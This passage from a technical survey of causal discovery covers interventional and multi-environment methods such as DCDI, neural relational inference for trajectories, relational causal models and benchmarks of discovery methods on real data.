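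Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, combined interventional data with the NOTEARS acyclicity constraint. In their method, DCDI, a neural network models the distribution of each variable given its parents, and a mask hides all the other variables from the network. Each possible arrow has a probability of appearing in the mask, and training adjusts these probabilities along with the networks, subject to the constraint. Each variable has one network for all the data sets in which its mechanism is unchanged, and separate networks for those in which an intervention changes it. The score therefore favours graphs in which each variable's mechanism stays the same across all the data sets where nobody intervened on it. Invariant causal prediction imposes the same requirement on a single target.

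DCDI can also learn which variables each intervention affected by penalizing each mechanism that changes. When only the variance of $X_1$ changes in the running example, the true graph requires one changed mechanism, the fork two, and the reversed chain three, so the penalty selects the true graph. If the noise in $Y$ also doubles, as when $s$ goes from 10 to 20, the true graph and the fork each require two changes, so the direction between exposure and illness is again undetermined.

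Brouillard and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring graph belongs to the correct interventional class, and that the unknown intervention targets can also be identified. The proof assumes faithfulness, no hidden causes, sufficiently flexible networks, unlimited data and a data set known to be observational. It also assumes that training finds the best score, which gradient descent does not guarantee. In simulations with 10 or 20 variables and 10,000 samples, DCDI performed best on the denser graphs, while GIES often performed best on linear data, where its assumptions hold.

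PC can also use environments. The joint causal inference framework, which Brouillard and colleagues describe, adds context variables such as an environment label $E$ to the data. If only the exposure changes, PC finds that $E$ and $Y$ are independent given $X_1$. Nothing in the system affects the label, so $E \to X_1$, and the remaining arrows must be $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. If only the laboratory changes, PC finds $Y \to X_2 \leftarrow E$ but cannot orient the edge between $X_1$ and $Y$.

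### Three environments for general mechanisms

Counting changed mechanisms doesn't help when every mechanism changes. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (2026), Montagna and Locatello consider the case where all the noise distributions shift but the functions stay the same. They prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are then enough to identify the graph, for any smooth invertible functions and almost any noise. Earlier results for similarly general mechanisms needed more environments as the number of variables grew, or assumed Gaussian noise.

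Their two-variable argument starts from $Y := f(X_1, N)$, where we can recover the noise value $n$ from $x_1$ and $y$. By the change-of-variables formula, the log density in environment $e$ is

$$\log p^e(x_1, y) = \log p^e(x_1) + \log p^e(n) + \log\left|\frac{\partial n}{\partial y}\right|.$$

The last term depends only on $f$, so it is the same in every environment. Subtracting the log density in auxiliary environment $e$ from that in the base environment cancels it. Let $a_e(x_1)$ and $b_e(n)$ be the derivatives of the differences that remain, for the exposure and the noise respectively. The gradient of the difference then has the components

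$$D^e_Y = \frac{\partial n}{\partial y}\, b_e(n), \qquad D^e_{X_1} = a_e(x_1) + \frac{\partial n}{\partial x_1}\, b_e(n).$$

The factor $\partial n / \partial y$ may depend on $x_1$, but it is also the same in both auxiliary environments, so dividing $D^1_Y$ by $D^2_Y$ cancels it. The remaining ratio, $b_1(n)/b_2(n)$, depends only on the noise and is therefore independent of $X_1$. The corresponding ratio for $X_1$ involves both sources and generally depends on $Y$, so the effect is the variable whose ratio is independent of the other variable. We can compute both ratios from the observed densities without knowing $f$.

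The linear Gaussian case, where the causal direction cannot be identified from a single data set, provides a simple check. Let $Y := X_1 + N$, where $X_1$ and $N$ have variances 10 and 10 in the base environment, 5 and 10/3 in the first auxiliary environment, and 10/3 and 5 in the second.

| Component | First auxiliary | Second auxiliary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ | $0.2\,n$ | $0.1\,n$ | 2 |
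| $X_1$ | $0.1\,x_1 - 0.2\,n$ | $0.2\,x_1 - 0.1\,n$ | $(x_1 - 2n)/(2x_1 - n)$ |

The ratio for $Y$ is 2 for every patient, so it is independent of the exposure. The ratio for $X_1$ varies, and its distribution depends on the severity. The method correctly identifies $Y$ as the effect.

With more variables, the same test finds a variable that has no effect on the others. The algorithm removes it and repeats the test on the rest to build a causal order. Independence tests can then determine the arrows.

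Montagna and Locatello also prove that three such environments determine counterfactuals. Although their theorem covers continuous variables, the earlier example of two hospitals shows why a shift in the noise can reveal more than an intervention on the treatment. Recovery in that example depended on a fair coin flip, which one hospital reversed for untreated patients, and no experiment on the treatment could tell the hospitals apart. If the coin's bias shifts to 70%, however, 70% of treated patients recover in both hospitals, but the recovery rate among the untreated is 70% in one and 30% in the other.

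The assumptions are demanding. There must be no hidden common causes, no selection into the sample and no cycles, and the noise of every variable must shift between environments. The last requirement is the opposite of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, under which most mechanisms stay the same. Montagna and Locatello acknowledge that it is strong for large graphs and show that a violation can be detected from the data, but they leave open how much of the graph remains identifiable if only some of the noise shifts. The functions must also stay the same across environments. If a laboratory instrument starts to read one unit too high, this assumption still holds because the error counts as a shift in the noise, but if it starts to read 10% too high, the function has changed.

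Montagna and Locatello tested the method only on synthetic data, with 3 to 20 variables, Gaussian noise, 3,000 samples per environment, and either linear functions or random neural networks. They measured the share of true arrows that the inferred order ruled out, which would be about 0.5 for a random order. It was about 0.1 for three variables and 0.3 for twenty. Four single-environment methods, including LiNGAM, did no better than random, but the data violated their assumptions. The comparison included no other multi-environment method, such as DCDI. Montagna and Locatello describe their algorithm mainly as a check on the theory and leave practical methods for real data to future work.

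## Inferring interactions from trajectories with neural relational models

PC, GES and LiNGAM infer one causal graph from a table of independent samples. In recordings of moving objects, however, each position depends on earlier ones, and each recording may have its own graph. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya et al., 2018) describes NRI, a model that infers a separate interaction graph for every recording. During training, NRI is given no correct graphs and learns to infer interactions because they help it predict how the objects move.

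### From trajectories to interactions and back

Suppose three balls, A, B and C, move along a line, and an invisible spring joins A and B. Neural relational inference (NRI) takes as input the position and velocity of each ball over 49 time steps. Its encoder assigns each pair of balls an interaction type, and its decoder uses those types to predict the next positions.

The encoder is a graph neural network, which computes a message for each connected pair of objects, adds up the messages arriving at each object, and updates the object's representation. It uses the same small networks for every pair. Since the true connections are unknown, the encoder starts by connecting all the balls, which gives six ordered pairs. In the first pass, a pair's representation depends only on the trajectories of its two objects. The second pass adds information from the other objects, so if C pulled on B, the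 encoder could account for that when judging whether A does too.

The encoder then gives each pair a score for each interaction type and converts the scores into probabilities. If the pair (A, B) scores 2 for "spring" and −1 for "none", the probability of a spring is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{-1}) \approx 0.95$.

The decoder has a separate message network $f_k$ for each interaction type $k$. It predicts the next state of object $j$ as

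$$\hat x_j^{t+1} = x_j^t + g\Big(x_j^t,\ \sum_{i \ne j}\sum_k z_{ij,k}\, f_k(x_i^t, x_j^t)\Big),$$

where $z_{ij,k}$ is 1 if the pair has type $k$ and 0 otherwise. If "none" sends no message, the prediction for C depends only on C's own state, while the prediction for A also depends on B.

Together, the two parts form a variational autoencoder. In such a model, the encoder turns each example into a probability distribution over a hidden code, and the decoder reconstructs the example from a code drawn from that distribution. Here the code is the graph $z$. Training maximises

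$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)].$$

Apart from a constant, the first term is the negative squared prediction error divided by $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is a fixed noise variance. The second term penalizes the encoder's probabilities $q$ for differing from a prior $p(z)$. With an even prior over two types, the penalty is about 0.5 for a pair with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and zero for a pair with 0.5 each, so a confident assignment improves the objective only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. A prior that favours "none" gives sparser graphs.

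Choosing a discrete type would block training by gradient descent, because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the choice unchanged. During training, Kipf and colleagues therefore replace the choice with

$$z_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((h_{ij} + g_{ij})/\tau\big),$$

where $h_{ij}$ holds the scores, $g_{ij}$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. Picking the largest entry of $h_{ij} + g_{ij}$ would select each type with exactly the encoder's probability. The softmax is a smooth approximation that approaches an all-or-nothing choice as $\tau$ goes to zero. At $\tau = 0.5$, scores of 2 and −1 with noise of 0.3 and 0.9 give weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The decoder receives an almost pure spring message, and gradients can still reach the scores.

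The decoder could also ignore the graph, because interactions have little effect over a single time step. Suppose A and B start at rest at positions 0 and 2, and at each step the spring changes each ball's velocity by a tenth of the distance between them. A moves to 0.20, 0.56 and 1.01. A decoder that assumes constant velocity makes errors of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.09 if it receives the true state before each step. If it continues from its own predictions, it predicts that A never moves, and the errors grow to 0.20, 0.56 and 1.01. Kipf and colleagues therefore run the decoder on its own predictions for ten steps before giving it the true state again.

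### Results on simulated and real motion

Kipf and colleagues simulated balls on springs, charged particles, and Kuramoto oscillators, which shift one another's phases. Each pair of balls or oscillators interacted with probability one half, while charged particles always attracted or repelled each other. The table shows the percentage of pairs classified correctly; guessing would classify about 50% correctly. The correlation baseline applies a threshold to the correlation between two objects' paths, and the supervised baseline trains NRI's encoder on the true graphs.

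| System | Objects | Correlation | NRI | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 5 | 52.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Charged particles | 5 | 55.8 | 82.1 | 95.0 |
| Oscillators | 5 | 62.8 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Springs | 10 | 50.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Charged particles | 10 | 51.4 | 70.8 | 94.6 |
| Oscillators | 10 | 59.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |

NRI matched supervised training on springs but did much worse than it on charged particles and on ten oscillators. A model trained on springs classified 98.4% of pairs correctly in a test with no springs.

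With five balls on springs, NRI's error 20 steps ahead was about 300 times lower than that of a decoder that connected every pair in the same way. For charged particles, NRI got about 18% of the interactions wrong, yet its error was only 1% higher than that of a decoder given the true graph at one step ahead, and 24% higher at 20 steps. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant particles barely affect each other, so misclassifying their interactions changes the predictions little. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the whole graph is right.

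Kipf and colleagues also applied NRI to 31 tracked points on a walking person, where they could measure only prediction error because real motion has no known graph to compare with. NRI predicted long stretches of movement better than recurrent networks or a fully connected decoder, and running the encoder again at every step improved its predictions further. Surprisingly, using the skeleton as the graph gave rather poor predictions. One learned interaction type mostly linked a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand.

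### Removing NRI's restrictions

NRI infers one graph for a whole recording, although the interactions may change during it. In *Dynamic Neural Relational Inference for Forecasting Trajectories*, Graber and Schwing (2020) infer a new graph at every time step. During training, their encoder uses both past and future positions, while a second network learns to match the encoder's output from past positions alone. At test time, when the future is unknown, the second network replaces the encoder.

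They tested this on three simulated particles, two of which push the third away when it comes within a distance of 1. Their method's F1 score, which combines the share of inferred interactions that are real with the share of real interactions found, was 54.3 out of 100, compared with 27.1 for NRI.

NRI also assigns only one interaction type to each pair of objects. If three kinds of force can act in any combination, it needs $2^3 = 8$ types, and identifying two forces out of three earns no credit. *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems* (Webb, Day and colleagues, 2019) gives each kind of force its own layer of the graph. With springs and charges together, this raised the share of pairs with both forces correctly identified from 89.1% to 94.0%. With a third force added, the share with all forces correct was 63.3%, compared with 57.9% for NRI, but both figures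 had standard errors of about six percentage points.

Webb and colleagues also found that NRI's encoder can use the interaction types to store a compressed copy of the trajectories. The decoder then reconstructs the trajectories from a graph that doesn't describe the interactions. To prevent this, they give the encoder the first half of each trajectory and have the decoder predict the second half. Without this change, the accuracy of the inferred graph often stayed at chance.

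Another weakness is sensitivity to orientation. Rotating a whole scene by 90 degrees changes NRI's input coordinates but not the physics. *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems* (Kofinas, Nagaraja and Gavves, 2021) describes the scene around each object relative to that object's position and heading, then rotates the predictions back. In the paper's comparison on Graber and Schwing's three particles, this method achieved an F1 of 88.9, compared with 60.8 for the dynamic method and 26.5 for NRI. The benefit is smaller where absolute position matters, as on a basketball court.

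### Amortised causal discovery

Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969, is a common way to look for causes in time series. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other's future, given the past of all the other series. The usual methods fit a prediction model to each recording and read the causal graph from its parameters, so they must fit a new model whenever the graph changes.

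Löwe, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Amortized Causal Discovery*, point out that different graphs may share the same dynamics. Two groups of neurons have different wiring, for example, but a connected neuron may influence its neighbour in the same way in both. Löwe and colleagues write this for recording $s$ as

$$x_s^{t+1} = g(x_s^{\le t}, G_s) + \varepsilon_s^{t+1},$$

with a different graph $G_s$ for each recording and one function $g$ for all of them. One encoder learns to infer the graphs and one decoder learns $g$. After training, the encoder produces a graph for a new recording without refitting, so the cost of learning is spread over many recordings, or amortised.

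Their implementation is based on NRI and fixes one interaction type to send no message. They also simulated one-way influences, so that the direction of each edge matters. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen real edge scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Netsim contains simulated brain scans of 50 subjects, all with the same graph of 15 regions.

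| Method | Oscillators | Netsim |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger causality | 0.647 | 0.503 |
| Neural Granger causality | 0.574 | 0.624 |
| Transfer entropy | 0.560 | 0.543 |
| Mutual information | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Amortised causal discovery | 0.952 | 0.688 |

The method also scored 0.999 on particles with one-way springs. Its advantage on the oscillators comes partly from training on 50,000 simulations with the same dynamics, while the other methods had only the test recording. However, it beat them with fewer than 50 training simulations when Löwe and colleagues adjusted the graph for each test recording to fit the learned decoder.

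On Netsim, where all the recordings share one graph, mutual information did better. *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (2026) argues that such statistical measures fail under complex nonlinear dynamics. The oscillator results fit that view, but the Netsim result shows that a simple measure can still do better when there are no other graphs to learn from.

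Löwe and colleagues tested two kinds of hidden variable. In one experiment, a hidden temperature set the strength of all the forces in a recording. Having the encoder estimate the temperature improved the inferred graphs. However, for this test they gave the decoder the true equations of motion, which would rarely be available in practice.

In the other experiment, they hid one of the five particles. Ignoring it gave an AUROC of 0.946, and adding a variable for its path raised this to 0.979, close to the 0.99 achieved with every particle visible. The estimated path had a squared error of 0.0375, hardly better than the 0.0397 from using the average path of the visible particles. The extra variable apparently still captured enough of the hidden particle's influence to improve the inferred graph.

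*Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that complete recordings are available during training but that some objects are hidden when the method is used. The method first estimates the missing trajectories from the visible ones. It then alternates between inferring the graph with NRI and using the graph to improve the trajectories. On springs, charged particles and oscillators with one to five hidden objects, it recovered the interactions among the visible objects more accurately than NRI applied to those objects alone, though it did not forecast their motion more accurately on every system.

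### When an inferred edge is a cause

NRI's training rewards edges that improve prediction, but an edge can do this without being causal. Let $U$ be a hidden series of independent values with variance 1, and let

$$X^t := U^{t-1}, \qquad Y^t := U^{t-2} + N^t,$$

where the noise $N^t$ also has variance 1. Since $X^{t-1} = U^{t-2}$, knowing the past of $X$ cuts the squared error in predicting $Y$ from 2 to 1. $X$ therefore Granger-causes $Y$. But setting $X$ to any value by intervention leaves $Y$ unchanged, because $X$ doesn't appear in the equation for $Y$.

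The link between a walker's hands may be similar. The position of one hand helps predict that of the other because the nervous system coordinates both. Recordings of normal walking cannot show whether holding one arm still would change the swing of the other.

For Granger causality to agree with the causal graph, Löwe and colleagues require that the data include every relevant variable and that causes act between time steps, not within one. Slow sampling can violate the second condition. If springs join A to B and B to C, a push on A can reach C through B before the next measurement, so A seems to affect C directly.

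Their method also assumes that the edges and equations stay the same throughout each recording and that all recordings share the same dynamics. They acknowledge that these assumptions cannot be verified in practice, and they leave open the conditions under which their method is guaranteed to find the correct graph.

They do prove that if the encoder assigns "none" to the edge from $i$ to $j$, then $i$ does not Granger-cause the decoder's prediction of $j$. This result depends on fixing one interaction type to send no message. In NRI's charged-particle experiment, both types sent messages, so neither meant that there was no influence. The proof also treats the graph as given, although the encoder computes it from the trajectories. The compressed copies that Webb and colleagues found show that information about an object can reach the decoder through the interaction types themselves.

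Even with a correct graph, the decoder may mispredict an intervention that pulls A and B further apart than they ever were in training.

### Interventions when the number of objects varies

An ordinary structural causal model has a fixed list of variables, but the number of cars can differ from one traffic scene to the next. NRI has a similar restriction. *Learning Disease-Sensitive Latent Interaction Graphs From Noisy Cardiac Flow Measurements* (2026) describes current versions as requiring the same objects throughout a recording, although Graber and Schwing had already applied their version to traffic in which vehicles and pedestrians enter and leave.

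*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) defines causal models for such systems. Each attribute of each type of object has one mechanism, so all cars share the mechanism that determines whether a car brakes. The inputs to a mechanism can include the attributes of any number of related objects, such as all the pedestrians in the car's path. Given the objects in a scene and their relations, the model expands into an ordinary structural causal model with separate variables for each car, pedestrian and signal. An intervention then replaces the equation of one particular object.

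In their example, a signal shows "walk" with probability 0.3. A pedestrian crosses if every signal controlling them shows "walk", but does the opposite with probability 0.4. A car brakes if any signal controlling it shows "walk" or any pedestrian in its path is crossing, but does the opposite with probability 0.2.

Suppose one signal controls a car and a pedestrian in the car's path. If an officer makes the pedestrian wait, the car brakes with probability $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$. If we only observe the pedestrian waiting, the probability is 0.33, because waiting is evidence that the signal does not show "walk". If the officer makes the pedestrian cross, the probability is 0.8, so crossing raises the probability of braking by 42 percentage points compared with being made to wait.

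A second scene adds another pedestrian, controlled by the same signal and in the path of the same car. Making the first pedestrian wait now gives a braking probability of 0.55, because the car may still have to brake for the second. The effect of the first pedestrian crossing therefore falls to 25 percentage points, even though the mechanisms are the same in both scenes.

Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that, without further assumptions, data from some scenes do not determine even the observational distribution in a scene with a different structure. Suppose every car in the training scenes obeys at most one signal. The data would then be the same whether a car brakes when any of its signals shows "walk" or only when an odd number do. When a car obeys two signals that both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, it brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

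They also prove that observational data from a scene do not determine all the effects of interventions in that scene if some type of object or relation has at least two attributes. This resembles the causal hierarchy theorem, but the proof is harder because the rival model, which fits the same data but predicts different effects, must also use the same mechanism for every object of a type.

Some of these questions can be answered if the causal graph is known. In the simplest case, a car's response in a new scene can be learned from a car in a training scene if both cars have the same numbers of signals and pedestrians and no hidden common causes affect either car's braking. If the graph also specifies that only the presence of at least one "walk" signal matters, the response of a car with two signals can be learned from a car with one.

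For harder cases, Ejaz and Bareinboim train a neural network for each mechanism and reuse it for every object of that type. They fit the networks to the data twice, once to minimize the answer to the causal question and once to maximize it. If the two answers agree, the question is identifiable. They prove this procedure correct for attributes with finitely many values, a bounded number of related objects and no hidden common causes between different objects. The proof assumes exact distributions, but in practice the networks learn from samples.

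They tested the networks on simulated traffic and supplied both the relations and the causal graph, so the networks did not have to discover either. The task was to predict how often a car would brake if all the pedestrians in its path had to cross. In cases where the answer is identifiable in theory, the squared error was often about 100 times lower than that of networks that ignored the relations or the causal structure. As expected from the theory, the method failed when it was trained on cars with at most one signal and tested on a car with two. Adding a second training scene largely fixed this.

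In a further test, networks trained on scenes of two cars, one behind the other, were used to estimate effects in a scene with three. Each car had two attributes with a hidden common cause. The smallest and largest estimates converged for the effect of one car on another, which is identifiable, but stayed far apart for the effect of one attribute on the other within the same car, which is not identifiable.

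## How well causal discovery works on real data

Most of the evidence for the discovery methods described so far comes from simulations, where the true graph is known. Real data sets with a trustworthy graph are rare, and the same methods usually do much worse on them.

### Scoring a graph

Suppose a gene $G$ also raises the severity of the illness in the running example. The true graph then has three arrows, $X_1 \to Y$, $G \to Y$ and $Y \to X_2$. Precision ($P$) is the share of inferred arrows that are correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of true arrows that the method found. The F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn the inferred graph into the true one, although some software counts a reversal as two errors.

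Another measure, the structural intervention distance (SID), is based on estimating the effect of one variable on another by adjusting for the first variable's parents in the inferred graph. The SID counts the ordered pairs of variables for which this estimate would be wrong even with unlimited data. Four variables form 12 ordered pairs.

| Inferred graph | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
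| Adds $X_1 \to X_2$ | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0 |
| Omits $G \to Y$ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses $Y \to X_2$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 4 |
| No arrows | – | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The first three graphs have the same SHD, but the reversed arrow is far more harmful than the other errors. It leaves the laboratory reading $X_2$ with no inferred parents, so the analyst mistakes the reading's correlations with the illness, the exposure and the gene for effects of the reading. The analyst also concludes that the illness has no effect on the reading. The superfluous arrow does no harm because it only leads to an unnecessary adjustment.

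All these scores require the true graph. To confirm a single arrow by experiment, researchers must change the supposed cause while holding every other variable fixed, and a system of 38 variables has 1,406 possible arrows. They therefore mostly rely on simulators or on graphs drawn by experts.

### When variance gives the order away

In the running example at $s = 10$, the exposure has variance 10, the illness 20 and the reading 21. Sorting the variables by increasing variance gives the causal order. Regressing each variable on the earlier ones then gives the arrows, since the illness has a weight of 1 on the exposure, and the reading has a weight of 1 on the illness and 0 on the exposure.

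Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that variance tends to grow along the causal order in simulated data, because each variable inherits variance from its parents and adds its own noise. They call the agreement between the variance order and the causal order varsortability. With typical simulation settings, a simple baseline that exploits varsortability matched some of the continuous optimisation methods, the family that includes NOTEARS. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to the same variance, those methods found neither the true graph nor its Markov equivalence class.

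In real data, variances depend on the choice of units. Halving the exposure's unit, the change that made NOTEARS prefer a wrong graph, also moves the exposure from first place to last when variables are ordered by variance. Researchers can standardise simulated data to remove the pattern in the variances, but Reisach and colleagues show that a pattern in the covariances remains. For example, in a chain of four variables where each equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the correlations between neighbours rise from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87. A method can still use them to infer which end comes first.

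### Models pretrained on simulated systems

Some recent discovery methods learn the whole task from simulated examples. Like amortised causal discovery on trajectories, they reuse one trained model across many data sets, but they take an ordinary table as input. *TabCausal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on systems that vary in their graphs, mechanisms, noise, size and number of samples. The model receives a table of values and a mask that marks which values were set by an intervention. It returns a probability for every possible arrow, and training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true graph. A new data set then needs only one pass through the network.

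The output depends on the simulator as well as the data. A model minimizes cross-entropy when the probability it gives an arrow equals how often that arrow appears among the simulated systems that would produce the same table. With Gaussian noise, the running example's data fit $X_1 \to Y$ and $Y \to X_1$ equally well. If the exposure causes the illness in 70% of the matching simulated systems, the ideal output for $X_1 \to Y$ is 0.7, however many patients the table contains. So Li and colleagues do not claim that their model finds a unique graph from observational data alone, though interventions can narrow the possibilities.

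In *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction*, Xu, Mameche and Vreeken (2026) train a model without known graphs. The model orders the variables, predicts missing entries only from earlier variables, and learns to favour orders that predict well. The justification assumes additive noise, so the method relies on an assumption about the mechanisms instead of labelled graphs.

*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) trains a model that receives, in addition to the data table, 45 statistics for each pair of variables, including measures of dependence and of asymmetry between the two directions. The model outputs a probability for each arrow and, for each pair, a separate probability that the two variables share a hidden cause. Its training systems had 2 to 50 variables and 100 to 599 samples.

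On 14 real and semi-synthetic data sets, FoundCause had an average F1 of 0.531, against 0.516 for GRaSP, a classical search over orderings of the variables. Each had the best F1 on three of the 14. FoundCause had a clearer lead in structural Hamming distance per variable, where lower is better, with 0.875 against 0.956 for TabCausal, the next best.

Blöbaum and colleagues also retrained the model without some of its parts. Without the pairwise statistics, F1 fell to 0.169, so the network had learned little about discovery from the raw tables alone. Removing the part that detects hidden causes raised F1 to 0.571. That part was also not very accurate when they hid 15% of the variables in each data set. Its F1 for identifying pairs with a hidden common cause was 0.087, compared with 0.064 for FCI.

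The Tübingen cause–effect pairs are a simpler test, in which a method takes data on two real variables and predicts which causes the other. FoundCause got 76.5% of 102 pairs right, while SLOPPY and HECI, two methods designed for pairs, each got 60.3%. But many pairs come from the same source, and the benchmark's standard weighting counts those pairs less. With the weights, SLOPPY scored 69.8%, HECI 68.9% and FoundCause 68.4%. SLOPPY's lead of 1.4 points is equivalent to less than two pairs of average weight, so the three perform about equally on this measure.

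### Thirteen real data sets

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who also developed TabCausal, built *CausalArena*, a common test for 18 methods. It combines 1,200 simulated systems with 13 real data sets, including measurements of proteins in cells, weather records and the performance of an online shop's servers. The baseline puts the variables in random order and regresses each on the earlier ones. It can find pairs that are associated, but the direction it assigns them is random.

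The table gives average F1 scores. The first column covers the 1,000 simulated systems that are not modelled on any real process. The last covers the seven real data sets that include interventions.

| Method | Simulated | Real, observations only | Real, with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.39 | – |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.21 | – |
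| Random-order regression | 0.28 | 0.20 | – |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.18 | – |
| IGSP | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.16 | – |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.13 | – |

The best method on observational data, the pretrained model introduced in *CDFM* (2026), exceeded the baseline by 0.19. Eight of the 17 discovery methods scored below the baseline. FoundCause, which led on all three kinds of simulated system, exceeded the baseline by 0.01.

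Overlap between the training and test simulators does not seem to explain FoundCause's drop on real data. Li and colleagues looked separately at the kinds of graph, mechanism and noise that its documentation does not list as training material, and FoundCause still scored about 60% higher than the average of four classical search methods. A model can therefore generalise well from some simulated systems to others and still do badly on real data. More samples may not help much either, since FoundCause's F1 on simulated systems of 30 variables rose only from 0.64 to 0.66 when the sample size grew from 1,000 to 10,000.

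FoundCause's score of 0.531 in its developers' tests is hard to compare with 0.21 because the test collections differ. Both include the protein data, the server data and a physical device, but the developers' collection also includes data generated from published networks.

The averages for real data are also imprecise, because four of the 13 data sets come from the same online shop and several are tiny. TabCausal scored 0.86 on a heart-arrhythmia data set and 0 on an ozone data set, each with four variables and three arrows. Li and colleagues point out that the published graphs come from experts or are motivated by experiments, and that nobody has independently verified them as the unique true graphs.

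Interventions raised TabCausal's average score from 0.37 to 0.46 on the seven data sets that have them. They barely changed the scores of GIES, although GIES was designed to use them.

### Company filings

Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, tried to measure why discovery fails. They followed 2,901 American public companies over 31 quarters, recording 71 types of corporate action, such as personnel changes, and 11 financial statement items. Annotators judged whether each type of action directly affects each item, and labelled 222 pairs direct, 429 not direct and the rest uncertain.

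The main score is the AUROC, computed by comparing direct and "not direct" pairs that share an action. A method can score well above 0.5 without any company data, because the labels depend heavily on the financial item. For example, scoring each pair by how often the annotators linked the same item to other actions gives 0.860. Jonnalagedda and colleagues therefore add two corrections. The first, the "excess", is a method's score minus its score on data in which they moved the actions to other quarters. The second, in the last column, ranks pairs only against others with the same item.

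| Method | Main score | Excess | Within item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| LiNGAM for panel data | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ (a relative of PC for time series) | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Linear Granger causality | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| NOTEARS for time series, nonlinear | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| Neural Granger causality | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
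| NOTEARS for time series, linear | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

Plain cross-correlation, which considers one pair at a time and does not try to separate direct from indirect effects, performed best on all three measures. Its lead within items is less certain because the error ranges overlap. Jonnalagedda and colleagues chose each method's settings using the labels, so the scores are more likely to overstate the methods' performance than to understate it. However, PCMCI+ required too much computation to run without restrictions.

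The data violate several conditions that discovery methods need. Extreme values dominate even after trimming, with the top 1% of rows accounting for 27% to 76% of each item's sum of squares. Five of the 11 items are close to random walks, so a company's past values largely determine its present ones. The items are also strongly related to one another.

Also, 40 of the 71 actions occur fewer than about 750 times, the number needed to reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. These rare actions account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs. For the typical action, 89% of occurrences fall in the same company and quarter as another action, which makes the actions' effects hard to separate.

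Jonnalagedda and colleagues tested whether the difficulty lies in the search for a graph by supplying the experts' graph and checking one of its implications. By d-separation, an action that is not a parent of an item should be independent of it given the item's parents. Adjusting for those parents should therefore separate direct from indirect pairs more clearly, but the score for items such as income and cash flow fell from 0.647 to 0.533. Between 64% and 83% of the associations they had detected among the "not direct" pairs remained after the adjustment.

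Hidden common causes, parents missing from the experts' graph, or limits of the tests could explain this. A hidden factor that explained just 1% of the remaining variance in both action and item would account for the typical surviving association. The labels are also uncertain, since all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. The result is therefore better evidence that these methods fail to recover expert opinion than that they fail to recover the true causes.

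### Experiments that supply the truth

Gene experiments can let researchers check causal discovery against measured effects instead of expert opinion, as in the yeast study that tested invariant causal prediction. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) describes Perturb-seq, in which biologists disturb known genes and measure gene activity in individual cells. The measurements are counts of RNA fragments, but most methods for interventional data assume continuous or Gaussian variables.

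Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures total effects, which don't show where the graph's arrows go. If gene A acts on gene C only through gene B, disturbing A still changes C, although the graph has no arrow from A to C. Researchers therefore often score predictions instead of graphs. *SCOUT* (2026), for example, uses data on 218,331 melanoma cells with interventions on 61 genes, and measures the probability that the fitted model assigns to cells left out of training. A model can do well on this measure with a partly wrong graph, as neural relational inference did on charged particles.

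Prediction scores can also be misleading. Jonnalagedda and colleagues cite a finding that simple baselines matched deep networks at predicting the effects of gene perturbations. When later researchers recalibrated the scores against positive and negative controls, the baselines no longer matched the networks.

Researchers can check individual arrows on physical devices whose physics is known, such as the Causal Chambers, which consist of a wind tunnel and the light tunnel described earlier. According to Kostin and colleagues, the light tunnel measures 41 variables, and experimenters can intervene on 32 of them. *FADO* (2026) reports that the reading of one of the tunnel's infrared sensors correlates at 0.90 with the outcome, although interventions show that the reading has no effect on the outcome. Both the reading and the outcome depend on the same controls. A popular method for ranking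 features by importance put this sensor first, while adjustment based on the published graph correctly suppressed it.

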